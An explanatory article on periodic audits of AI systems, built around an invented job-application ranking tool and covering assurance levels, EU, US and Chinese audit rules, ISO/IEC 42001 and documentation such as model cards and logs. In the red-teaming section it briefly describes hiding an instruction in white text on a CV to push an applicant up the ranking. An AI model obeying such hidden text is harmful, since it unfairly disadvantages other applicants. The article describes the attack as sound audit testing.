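# Periodic auditing of AI systems: records, impact assessments, access to information and compliance findings

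## What is a periodic audit of an AI system?

An audit of an AI system checks whether the system and the organisation behind it meet stated requirements. An auditor with some independence gathers evidence, compares it with the requirements and reports a conclusion to people who will rely on it. The audit is periodic if an auditor repeats it at intervals, for example once a year, while the system is in use.

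AI auditing borrows from two older practices. In financial auditing, accountants check a company's accounts against accounting rules. In audit studies, a social science method, researchers send matched applicants to landlords or employers and compare how they fare. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021) observed in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* that people now call almost any empirical study of an algorithm an audit. Compliance audits follow the financial sense of the term, checking a system against requirements.

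### An example: a tool that ranks job applications

One invented example is a tool that ranks job applications. Its provider, a software company, builds it on a language model from a larger AI company and adds a prompt, the standing instructions for scoring applications. A hotel chain buys and uses the tool, which makes the chain the deployer. For each vacancy, a recruiter enters a job description. The tool reads every CV and application form, scores each applicant from 0 to 100 and lists them by score. The top 20 form the shortlist. A typical vacancy draws about 300 applications, and busy recruiters rarely look far down the list.

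An auditor might check three requirements:

- No sex or ethnic group may reach the shortlist at less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group.
- A recruiter with training in the tool's limits must read an application before the chain rejects it.
- The provider must log every ranking, with the version of the model and prompt behind it, and must test each new version before release.

Requirements like these can come from a law, a technical standard, a contract or an organisation's own policy.

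### The parts of an audit

*Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), a voluntary standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented way of gathering evidence and using it to judge how far an organisation satisfies the audit criteria. Accountants also include the reader in their definition. *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), covers checks on matters other than past accounts. It names three parties: the practitioner who does the checking, the party responsible for the subject, and the intended users of the report. The responsible party may be one of those users but not the only one. For the hotel chain, the users might include a regulator, the chain's board, job applicants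 and other employers considering buying the tool.

In the example, the subject is the ranking tool as the chain uses it, and the criteria are the three requirements. The IAASB asks for criteria that are relevant, complete, neutral, understandable and reliable. Reliable criteria give reasonably consistent results when different practitioners apply them in similar circumstances. The 80% rule meets that standard, unlike "the tool should be fair". People can still dispute whether 80% is the right figure or whether equal shortlisting rates amount to fairness, and an auditor who applies the rule does not settle either question.

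Evidence means verifiable records, statements of fact and other information relevant to the criteria. Suppose the logs for one year show 12,000 applications, half from men and half from women, with 460 men and 340 women shortlisted. The shortlisting rates are 7.7% for men and 5.7% for women, so the women's rate is about 74% of the men's. The auditor compares this with the 80% rule and records a finding of nonconformity because the ratio is below 80%. The auditor then considers all the findings together to reach a conclusion.

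Unlike an impact assessment, an audit gives a definite result. An impact assessment is a documented analysis of whom a system may affect, how, and what will be done about it. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* that readers can act on a pass or a fail, while an impact assessment tends to end in an open list of risks.

Auditors can be independent to different degrees. ISO says they should be independent of the activity they audit where practicable, but accepts that a small organisation may not fully achieve this. Lam and colleagues set a stricter test for outside auditors, who must either have no contract with the auditee or, if the auditee pays them, have rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest.

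### Evaluation, red-teaming and monitoring

Auditors draw on several kinds of testing that are not themselves audits. One is evaluation, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as any activity that measures, characterises or analyses an AI system or the organisation that runs it. If the provider finds that its tool agrees with experienced recruiters on seven out of ten pairs of applicants, it has evaluated the tool. Nobody can call that result compliant or non-compliant until a requirement sets how much agreement is enough.

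Red-teaming is a search for failures. A red team might hide an instruction in white text on a CV and see whether the system moves the applicant to the top of the list. The method comes from adversarial security testing, and according to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) its main aim is to cover a system's whole "harm surface". A single success proves that a weakness exists but shows little about how often it matters in ordinary use, and a failed search may only mean that the team lacked time or skill. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) therefore places red-teaming within a wider programme of testing, evaluation, verification and validation.

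Monitoring means continually watching a system while it is in use, for example with a weekly chart of shortlisting rates and an alarm that goes off when a gap opens. The staff who do this usually work for the provider or deployer and may have no duty to report to anyone outside it.

All of this can become audit evidence. The auditor has to decide whether to produce it, which Lam and colleagues call direct assessment, or to inspect what the auditee produced, which they call indirect verification. When the auditor runs the tests, it is harder for the auditee to turn the audit into a formality. An auditor who reviews the auditee's tests can work faster and does not have to judge their own tests. Lam and colleagues work at BABL AI, a firm that sells such audits, and they base their procedure on indirect verification. The efficiency argument seems sound, but the independence argument is weaker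 because an auditor who only reads the auditee's tests may never learn what the auditee chose not to test.

Terminology also varies. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" for checks of the technology alone and "assurance" for checks of both technology and process, partly because "audit" sounds punitive.

### Who does the auditing

ISO sorts audits by the auditor's relation to the auditee. In a first-party or internal audit, the organisation checks itself or hires someone to do so. In a second-party audit, someone with an interest in the organisation, typically a customer, checks it. The hotel chain, for example, might send its own staff to inspect the provider's logs. Independent bodies, such as certification firms and regulators, carry out third-party audits. Writers on AI do not always follow this scheme. In *FLARE-AI* (2026), for instance, second parties are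 contractors who evaluate a system for its developer, though ISO would probably count much of their work as internal.

Auditors employed by the developer have more access to an AI system than outside auditors, but their findings are less credible. Raji, Smart and colleagues argued in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) that employees could examine training data and intermediate versions of a model, while outsiders could usually only send inputs to the finished product and study the outputs. Employees can also raise a problem before launch, when the developer can still abandon the product. However, Verma, Padh and Thelisson note in *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) that the public does not regard internal audits as independent, in part because organisations rarely share the results. The law does not always require an outside auditor. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues explain in *Conformity assessment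 procedures under the AI Act* (2026) that the provider of a hiring tool carries out its own conformity assessment under the EU AI Act.

### Model, system in use, organisation

An auditor can examine a model alone, the whole system as people use it, or the organisation that builds or runs it, and the results can differ sharply. When the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Amazon's face recognition product, the software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots. Amazon objected that the ACLU had not used the 99% confidence threshold Amazon recommended for public safety work. The ACLU replied that it had used the default setting, 80%. Vecchione and colleagues take this as a reason to audit systems as customers actually use them, because few customers can be relied on to change a default.

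An auditor has to examine something different for each of the three requirements for the ranking tool. The auditor could test shortlisting rates on the provider's premises with a sample of old applications, though the result would hold only for applicants and job descriptions like those in the sample. The auditor can find out whether recruiters read an application before rejecting it only at the hotel chain. The rule on logging and testing concerns the provider's organisational practices, so testing the model will not show whether staff follow it.

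Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of judging a whole from a part, such as clearing a company after testing one model. The same risk arises in hiring. Vecchione and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 100 audit studies of racial discrimination in employment. Only 13 of the studies followed applicants as far as a job offer. Substantial further discrimination occurred after the invitation to interview, where most of the studies had stopped. An auditor who checks only the ranking tool's shortlists therefore cannot vouch for the chain's hiring decisions.

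### Limited and reasonable assurance

The confidence a conclusion deserves depends on how much work supports it, and accountants distinguish two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states an opinion in positive form, such as that the hotel chain has complied, in all material respects, with the requirements. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk, and words the conclusion negatively, such as that nothing has come to light to suggest that the chain has not complied.

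In the example, an auditor giving limited assurance might interview the head of recruitment, study the provider's summary figures and look further only if something seemed wrong. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would want to recalculate the rates from the logs and watch recruiters at work. The IAASB sets the same threshold for a material error at both levels, because the threshold depends on what would influence the reader's decisions. The auditor is more likely to catch such an error when giving reasonable assurance.

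Reasonable assurance still falls short of certainty because auditors test selectively, exercise judgment, and rely mostly on evidence that is persuasive but not conclusive. Limited assurance is worded negatively, so a hurried reader can easily take "we found nothing" to mean "there is nothing". Brundage and colleagues have proposed a finer, four-level scale for the developers of the most capable models.

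### Why one check before release is not enough

An auditor's conclusion about a process covers only the period examined. The IAASB states that the practitioner offers no conclusion about whether the process will keep working in the same way. For AI systems, Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion that was accurate when reached may become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks".

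The ranking tool and the way it is used can change within a year. The AI company may replace the underlying model, and the provider may then rewrite the prompt to suit the new one. The chain may open hotels in another country, where applicants have qualifications the tool has rarely processed. Applicants may learn which phrases score well, and recruiters who once read the whole list may come to trust the top ten. If the only trained recruiter leaves, the chain cannot reject anyone without breaking the rule that a trained recruiter must read the application first. The other changes may not break any requirement, but each weakens last year's evidence.

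A system can also go wrong without changing, if the conditions around it change. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, imagine an insurer whose AI system charges high premiums in certain parts of town. An auditor traces the problem to data from a time when many young drivers lived there and had more accidents. The districts have since changed. The auditor draws up a remedy, and later audits check that the insurer keeps to it, which is a second reason to repeat audits. Annual audits will still miss what happens between them, so Brundage and colleagues would combine periodic audits of slow-moving matters such as governance with reviews after major changes and automated monitoring of the rest.

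### From housing tests to legal duties

In the 1940s and 1950s, American civic groups worked with researchers to document racial discrimination, which civil rights statutes did not yet forbid. Residents often collected the data themselves. In the 1970s, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large studies in which people posed as home seekers, and these found widespread discrimination against Black tenants and buyers. Researchers later turned to fictitious résumés, which are cheaper to send and easier to match. In the best-known study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements with four résumés each, varying the names to suggest the applicant's race. Employers called back applicants with white-sounding names more often.

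These experiments differ from a compliance audit in two ways that still cause confusion. The landlords and employers did not know they were being tested, and the researchers wanted to estimate how common discrimination was, not to reach a verdict on any one landlord. In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed applying the method to internet platforms. They saw that the aim would change, because a researcher who tests a search engine usually wants to learn about that particular search engine.

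Such work had already begun. Lecture slides by Penn HCI, a university human-computer interaction group, cite Latanya Sweeney's 2013 finding that Google's advertisements were 25% more likely to suggest an arrest record for Black-sounding names than for white-sounding ones. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported racial bias in COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict reoffending. The tool's maker disputed the result using a different measure of fairness, and the two sides had no agreed criterion for settling the dispute. Another outside audit found that facial analysis systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

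Most outside audits like these came after a system had affected people. In 2020, Raji and colleagues, most of them then at Google, responded with a framework for internal audits during development. Each stage produces documents, and the documents from all stages together form the audit report. The framework uses companies' published AI principles as criteria for lack of firmer standards, and Raji and colleagues acknowledged the complaint that such principles are vague.

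Laws set firmer criteria for auditing some systems. In 2023 New York City began enforcing a law that requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools, and the EU's Digital Services Act introduced audits of the largest online platforms. Lam and colleagues, who have carried out audits under the New York law, found that most AI audit rules and proposals said little about how to conduct an audit or who was qualified to do it.

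## Which rules require repeated AI audits, and how often?

Few laws require repeated audits of AI systems, and fewer require an outside auditor. As of December 2026, the EU's Digital Services Act and New York City's hiring law require yearly outside audits. China requires repeated audits of how organisations handle personal information, but usually lets an organisation audit itself. Illinois will require yearly outside audits of the largest AI developers from 2028. The EU AI Act covers far more systems than any of these laws, but lets most providers assess themselves.

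| Rule | Auditee | Audit criteria | Auditor | Interval | Who sees the report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, stand-alone systems (from 2 December 2027) | Providers of some biometric systems | The provider's approved quality management system | Notified body | "Periodic", no interval set | The provider |
| EU AI Act, regulated products (from 2 August 2028) | Providers of high-risk AI in products such as medical devices | The quality management system, alongside product law | Notified body, where product law involves one | "Periodic", though product law may set an interval | The provider |
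| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Duties under the Act and any voluntary codes the company has joined | Independent firm hired by the company | At least yearly | European Commission, national coordinator and, with redactions, the public |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies using automated hiring tools | Required calculations by sex and race or ethnicity, with no pass mark | Independent auditor | Within the year before use | The public, in summary |
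| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (audits from 2028) | Large frontier developers | Duties under the Act, including the developer's own safety framework | Independent third party hired by the developer | Yearly | Two state bodies and, with redactions, the public |
| China's personal-information audit measures | Organisations handling personal information | Personal-information law | Own staff or a professional firm | At least every two years above 10 million people, otherwise at reasonable intervals | The organisation, and the regulator if it ordered the audit |
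| ISO/IEC 42001 (voluntary) | Organisations seeking a certificate | The standard's requirements for managing AI | Certification body | Yearly, with full renewal every three years | The organisation, while customers usually see only the certificate |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. Stand-alone systems serve purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, education and law enforcement. The tool that ranks job applications is in this group. The other group is AI in products that already need safety approval under EU law, such as medical devices and lifts.

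The European Commission's text of *Article 43* prescribes "internal control", a procedure that involves no notified body, for every stand-alone area except biometrics. *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, sets out the steps. The provider verifies its own quality management system, checks its technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and confirms that its design process and plans for monitoring the product match that documentation.

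This procedure has no fixed schedule, and the provider must repeat it only after a substantial modification, such as an unplanned change of language model that affects compliance. A provider that left the ranking tool unchanged for five years would not need a second assessment, although it would still have to monitor the tool and answer to the authorities. Without a new law, the Commission can require notified bodies to assess hiring tools and other stand-alone systems. It must first consider how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

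Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, are the exception. Their providers may choose internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards (technical standards that the EU recognises as a way of meeting the Act) or common specifications that the Commission has issued instead. If neither exists, or the provider has applied a standard only in part, it must use an outside assessor, called a notified body. The delay in writing the standards therefore matters here, because without standards or common specifications every provider of a high-risk biometric system would need an outside assessment.

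The provider normally picks its notified body. If the police, immigration or asylum services will use the system, a public authority acts as the notified body instead. The 2026 amendment added another exception for companies that build a high-risk system on their own general-purpose model. If such a system needs a third-party assessment before release, the Commission appoints a notified body to act on its behalf.

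Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body first assesses the provider's quality management system. It separately examines the technical documentation of each AI system, may demand further tests or run its own, and issues a certificate if the system complies. It then keeps the quality management system under surveillance. Point 5.3 requires "periodic audits" to make sure that the provider maintains and applies the approved procedures. During these audits, the notified body may test certified systems again, and it must give the provider a report.

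Annex VII sets no interval for these audits, although many compliance guides state one. Other EU laws state the interval explicitly when one is compulsory. The Medical Device Regulation, for example, requires notified bodies to audit manufacturers at least once every 12 months. A reasonable guess is that notified bodies will also choose yearly audits under the AI Act, since many already work to a yearly cycle. A provider will have to check its agreement with its notified body for the actual interval.

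Under the European Commission's *Article 44*, the certificate, by contrast, lasts at most four years for stand-alone systems and five for AI in regulated products. The notified body can extend it for further periods of up to the same length, but only after a reassessment. If a system stops meeting the requirements, the notified body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate unless the provider corrects the problem by a set deadline.

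#### What the 2026 amendment changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. None of the audits described above is compulsory yet. The legislators cited late technical standards and the slow creation of national bodies to oversee assessments as reasons for the delay.

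According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a system already on the market on the relevant date comes under the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly. A provider that releases the ranking tool in autumn 2027 and never makes such a change may never have to assess it. The law firm Cooley adds that the provider could keep selling copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

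The amendment also extended the periodic audits to providers of AI in regulated products, though Parliament and the Council called the change a "technical correction". The original Article 43 applied only some parts of Annex VII to such AI, chiefly those on technical documentation and testing. The new version adds the assessment of the quality management system and point 5, which contains the periodic audits. Most makers of medical devices already receive yearly visits, so the number of visits may change little for them, but their auditors will have more to check.

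The extension has gaps. Some product laws let manufacturers that follow harmonised standards skip third-party assessment, and the amendment keeps that option if the standards also cover the AI requirements. It is unclear who would carry out the periodic audits when no notified body is involved. The amendment also removes machinery from the AI Act's direct high-risk regime and leaves AI safety rules for machines to machinery law.

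### Yearly audits of large online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates online services whether or not they use AI, but its audits must cover recommender systems, advertising systems and the other algorithms that affect whether a platform meets its duties. When AI is part of a very large platform, the 2026 amendment makes the platform's risk assessments and audits the starting point for checking that AI under the AI Act.

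Article 37 requires each very large platform or search engine to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out how auditors should carry it out. Each audit period must begin no later than the end of the previous one, so that there are no gaps. The auditor must reach reasonable assurance.

The auditor gives each duty a separate conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Comments may, for example, suggest better controls, but they may not cast doubt on compliance. If a platform broke a rule for two months and complied for the other ten, the auditor records a negative conclusion and notes the limited period. The auditor then combines the conclusions into an opinion on the Act's duties as a whole, and gives another opinion on each voluntary code the platform has joined.

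The criteria are weaker than this procedure suggests, because a platform has some influence over the standard it must meet. Many of the Act's duties are broad, such as the duty to reduce risks to society, and the Commission expects auditors to base their criteria on benchmarks that the platform uses. An auditor can criticise a poor benchmark, but if the platform has met it and the auditor still considers the platform compliant, the conclusion is "positive with comments".

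The rules on independence are stricter. An auditing firm may not sell the platform other services connected with the audited matters in the 12 months before or after the audit. It may not audit the same platform for more than ten consecutive years, and its fee may not depend on the result. The platform sends the report to the Commission and to the regulator in its home country, then publishes it within three months, removing confidential details if necessary. If the opinion is not fully positive, the platform has a month to adopt a report explaining how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or why it will not.

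### New York City's audits of hiring tools

Local Law 144 bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated hiring tool in New York City unless an independent auditor has carried out a bias audit of it within the past year. The duty falls on the deployer, so if the hotel chain used the ranking tool to fill jobs in the city, it would need the audit, though the provider might arrange it. The auditor must not have helped to develop, sell or use the tool, and must not have a financial interest in the provider or the employer.

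In this narrow audit, the auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and combinations such as Hispanic women, then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. The employer publishes a summary on its website before using the tool. The law sets no minimum ratio, so the chain in the example, where women reached the shortlist at 74% of the men's rate, could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaching Local Law 144. It might still face a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

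The method of calculation can matter as much as how often the audit is repeated. For tools that score applicants, the city's rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median, the middle score of the whole sample. But the ranking tool shortlists only the top 20 of about 300 applicants, so scoring just above or below the median hardly affects anyone's chances. If men's and women's scores both followed bell curves of the same width, and women were shortlisted at 74% of the men's rate, about 47% of women and 53% of men would score above the median. The ratio under the city's method would then be 89%, which looks far better.

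The city's rules also limit the law to tools whose output the employer relies on alone, weighs more heavily than any other factor or uses to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. An employer that says its recruiters treat the score as one consideration among several can conclude that it needs no audit. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

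### American states: one audit duty, several disclosure duties

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the duty covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. The developer must hire an independent third party with expertise in the safety of such models to check its compliance and internal controls every year.

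The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains each deviation and recommends improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, and publish a summary and a redacted version. A developer that skips the audit risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation.

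Much of the audit will check the developer against rules it wrote itself. The Illinois law requires each large developer to write and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous. A developer that sets loose thresholds could therefore pass more easily than one that sets strict ones. The law also calls for "generally accepted auditing standards", but the field has yet to settle what those are for frontier AI. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* treats the delay until 2028 as time to build the necessary expertise.

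Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires an independent audit, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. The RAISE Act imposes similar duties and, according to AI Law Tracker, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Advocates sought an audit requirement in both laws, but legislators dropped it, according to MultiState.

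Colorado's law concerns decisions about individuals, including hiring, and so comes closer to the ranking tool. The state's 2024 AI Act, SB 24-205, never took effect. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes its narrower replacement, SB 26-189, which applies from 1 January 2027. Deployers must tell people that they use automated decision technology. After an unfavourable decision, they must also explain the technology's part in it and how to correct wrong data. *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, adds that developers must give deployers information about a tool's limits and training data, and that deployers must keep records and offer human review. These duties could give an auditor plenty of evidence, but the law does not require anyone to commission an audit.

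The hotel chain would probably fall under the Colorado law, because a score that determines which applications a recruiter opens has more than a trivial effect on the outcome. California's separate rules on automated decisions start on the same day but cover fewer tools. They apply only where a business makes a decision without meaningful human involvement, so a chain might not be covered if its trained recruiters read every application and had the authority to override the score.

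Colorado's detailed rules were still an interim draft when the attorney general's office held a hearing on 26 October 2026. The office has said it will focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected that this statement does not bind future enforcement. Crenshaw, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked for a delay of at least 12 months.

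### China's personal-information audits

China's Personal Information Protection Law requires organisations to audit their handling of personal information regularly, including any handling by AI systems. Since 1 May 2025, measures from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, have required organisations handling the information of more than 10 million people to complete an audit at least once every two years. Organisations handling fewer people's information set a reasonable frequency for themselves. Separate rules require a yearly audit of how an organisation handles minors' information.

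The organisation may ordinarily use its own staff for the audit. The regulator can order an audit by a professional firm if it finds serious risks or if a large leak occurs, such as one exposing the information of a million people. The organisation must then submit the report and correct the problems. No firm may audit the same organisation more than three times in a row. Under the guidelines attached to the measures, auditors examine automated decisions for transparency and unfair treatment, which would cover a tool that ranks applicants. This is not a full audit of an AI system, since a system can handle personal information lawfully and still rank people badly.

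### Voluntary certification to ISO/IEC 42001

Organisations can also volunteer for repeated audits. In December 2023, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. It requires an organisation to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, and audit itself at planned intervals. The organisation can then ask an outside certification body to confirm that it meets these requirements.

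Certification follows a three-year cycle set by ISO's general rules for certifying management systems. In stage 1 of the initial audit, auditors review the organisation's documents and judge whether it is ready for stage 2, when they check whether staff follow the documented procedures. If the certification body grants a certificate, it returns for a surveillance audit within 12 months and at least once in each calendar year after that, until the renewal audit. A provider certified in March 2027 would have a surveillance audit by March 2028, another during 2029 and a renewal audit before the certificate expires in March 2030.

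Surveillance audits are lighter than the first audit. Auditors look at internal audits, complaints, significant changes and the correction of earlier nonconformities, but need not cover the whole system each time. A part of the organisation that they examined thoroughly in 2027 may receive little attention until 2030.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds to the general rules for certifiers by specifying what auditors must know about AI and how certifiers should work out the time an audit needs. Without these requirements, certifiers could compete for clients by offering audits that last only a day or two and are done by people without AI expertise.

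A certificate covers the management system within a stated scope, not the accuracy or fairness of any product. The provider of the ranking tool could hold one despite the gap between men and women if it had procedures for finding and handling such problems and followed them. The certificate also does not replace conformity assessment under the AI Act. An employer choosing a tool should read the scope first, since a certificate for a provider's customer-service chatbot does not cover its hiring products.

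## What records make an AI system auditable?

An AI system is auditable if an auditor can trace claims about it back to evidence. Verma and colleagues say this depends on whether the data, decisions and processes behind the system are available, accessible and traceable. They distinguish auditability from explainability. An auditor might be able to establish which model ranked a job applicant, and how well that model did in testing, even if nobody can explain why the applicant received that rank.

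Several kinds of record contribute, and each leaves something open.

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data documentation | Where the training and test data came from and whom they cover | Whether the system works |
| Model and system descriptions | What the provider built, from which parts and for what use | Whether customers use it that way |
| Test reports | How one version performed on one set of data | How it performs on other people, or after a change |
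| Risk file | Which dangers the provider considered and what it did about them | Dangers nobody thought of |
| Change history | What the provider changed, when, and who approved it | Changes a supplier made without notice |
| Operating logs | Which version ran, on what input and with what result | What people did with the result |
| Incident records | What went wrong and how the organisation responded | Failures nobody noticed or reported |
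| Minutes of decisions | Who knew of a problem, when, and why they went ahead | Anything people settled outside the meeting |

### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

Researchers proposed templates for some of these records before regulators did. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues published *Datasheets for Datasets*. They took the idea from electronics, where manufacturers supply each component with a sheet listing its operating limits and test results. Their datasheet is a list of questions for a dataset's creators: why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and labelled it, whether the people in it consented, which uses to avoid and who will maintain it. A datasheet for the ranking tool's test data might show that every application came from city hotels in one country. An auditor would then know not to rely on the test results for a beach resort abroad.

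In 2019, *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, proposed the model card, a short summary of a trained model that covers its intended uses, the uses its makers advise against, its data and its test results. The paper called for separate results for different groups, and for combinations such as older women, because a good average can hide poor performance for some people. AI companies later extended the idea to system cards, which also cover what surrounds the model, such as filters and usage rules. Leading developers now publish long system cards, largely about safety tests, with their major releases.

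All of these give an auditor a starting point. But they began as voluntary documents whose authors choose what to include, and the format doesn't require them to identify the exact file or version used to produce a result.

### The technical documentation required by the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act makes much of the same content compulsory. Under the European Commission's *Article 11*, the provider of a high-risk system must draw up technical documentation before release, keep it up to date, and make it clear enough for authorities and notified bodies to assess compliance. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission has to produce and notified bodies must accept. The European Commission's *Annex IV* sets the minimum contents in nine items:

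1. **General description.** The system's purpose, provider and version, and how that version relates to earlier ones. The provider also describes the hardware and software the system works with, the forms in which it sells the system, the user interface and the instructions for use.
2. **Development.** Any pre-trained model the provider used and how it adapted it; the design, what the system optimises for and any trade-offs; the computing resources; the origin, selection, labelling and cleaning of the training data; human oversight; changes planned in advance; cybersecurity; and the tests, with dated and signed reports.
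3. **Performance and control.** Expected accuracy, overall and for particular groups, along with the system's limits, foreseeable unintended outcomes and risks to health, safety and rights.
4. **Metrics.** Why the chosen measures of performance suit this system.
5. **Risk management.** How the provider identifies and controls risks.
6. **Changes.** What the provider has changed over the system's lifetime.
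7. **Standards.** The harmonised standards the provider has applied or, if it has applied none, its own way of meeting the requirements.
8. **Declaration of conformity.** A copy of the provider's formal statement that the system complies.
9. **Monitoring after release.** How the provider will check performance once customers are using the system.

Item 2 is the most useful to an auditor, because a named person must take responsibility for each test report. Item 4 may be the hardest to write well. The provider of the ranking tool could measure how often the tool agrees with experienced recruiters, but would then have to explain why agreement is a good measure if the recruiters themselves favour men.

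The list has two weaknesses for auditing. It applies only "as applicable to the relevant AI system", so the provider is the first to decide what to leave out. It also requires information about the test data but not a copy of them, so an auditor who wants to rerun a test may find that the provider has deleted the data.

### Logs and retention periods

Technical documentation describes a system, and logs record what it did on a given day. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after release and oversee its operation. This duty starts on 2 December 2027 for hiring tools, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

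The EU AI Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems. Their logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. The provider of a hiring tool, for example, has to work out for itself what to log. Version numbers seem necessary, since substantial modifications are hard to identify without them, but Article 12 does not mention them.

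Providers must keep the technical documentation, the quality management documents, the declaration of conformity, and any decisions or approved changes from a notified body for ten years after releasing a system, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping*. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* gives a minimum of six months for logs, but only those under the provider's control. Deployers must also keep the logs they hold for at least six months, according to a record-keeping guide from aai-institute.

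If the hotel chain deletes its logs after six months, an auditor who arrives in January for the yearly audit will find almost no logs from before the previous July. Article 19 requires a retention period that suits the system's purpose, which is a reason to keep a hiring tool's logs for longer. Data protection law may be a reason to delete them sooner, because they contain details of thousands of people the chain never hired.

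Even complete logs can miss what people do. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, argues that records of inputs, outputs and model versions are not enough when people and AI work together. Many serious failures come from confusion over who is responsible for what, or from oversight that nobody actually carries out. The chain's log might show that a recruiter opened an application for four seconds before rejecting it, but not whether the recruiter had read it earlier or assumed that a colleague had.

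### The quality management system

Article 17 of the AI Act also requires records of how the provider works in general. The provider must have written policies and procedures for design, testing, data management, changes, record-keeping, risk management and monitoring after release (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 17*).

The draft European standard *prEN 18286* (2025), from CEN/CLC JTC 21, the joint AI committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, describes these records in more detail. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, describes the draft as translating Article 17 into controls that organisations can implement and audit. The software vendor Lumenova AI (2025) has since updated its guide to say that CEN and CENELEC approved the standard on 12 July 2026. The EU had not yet cited it in its Official Journal, so following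 it did not create a legal presumption of compliance. The final wording may differ from the draft.

Under the draft, a provider's test plans must include numerical limits or another verifiable measure for accepting a result, and describe the test conditions so that someone else can reproduce the test. The provider must review both planned and unintended changes to a system. The draft also recommends, but does not require, that the provider keep detailed written evidence of every serious incident, the investigation and any action taken. Serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a ranking tool that illegally disadvantaged women could cause one. The provider would have to report it within 15 days.

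Under the draft, the provider must be able to link each version of its system to all the evidence and documentation that the standard requires. The draft also recommends linking that version to the versions of its components, such as AI models, and to datasets, but it uses "should" here, which in standards marks a recommendation, rather than "shall", which marks a requirement. A provider could therefore follow the draft without recording which language model each version of its tool used.

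### Records kept by developers of general-purpose models

The developer of the ranking tool's language model holds some of the records an auditor might want. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 11 Technical Documentation Referred to in Article 53(1), Point (a)* lists what providers of general-purpose models must document, including the model's intended tasks, architecture, size, release date, training process, data sources, computing power and energy use. For models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable ones, the developer must also document its evaluation methods and results and describe any adversarial testing.

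The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns the basic list into a standard form. Companies that sign it agree to update the form when the model changes and to keep earlier versions for ten years after the model's release. The code's safety chapter adds a separate report for each model with systemic risk, in which the developer explains why it considers the risks acceptable.

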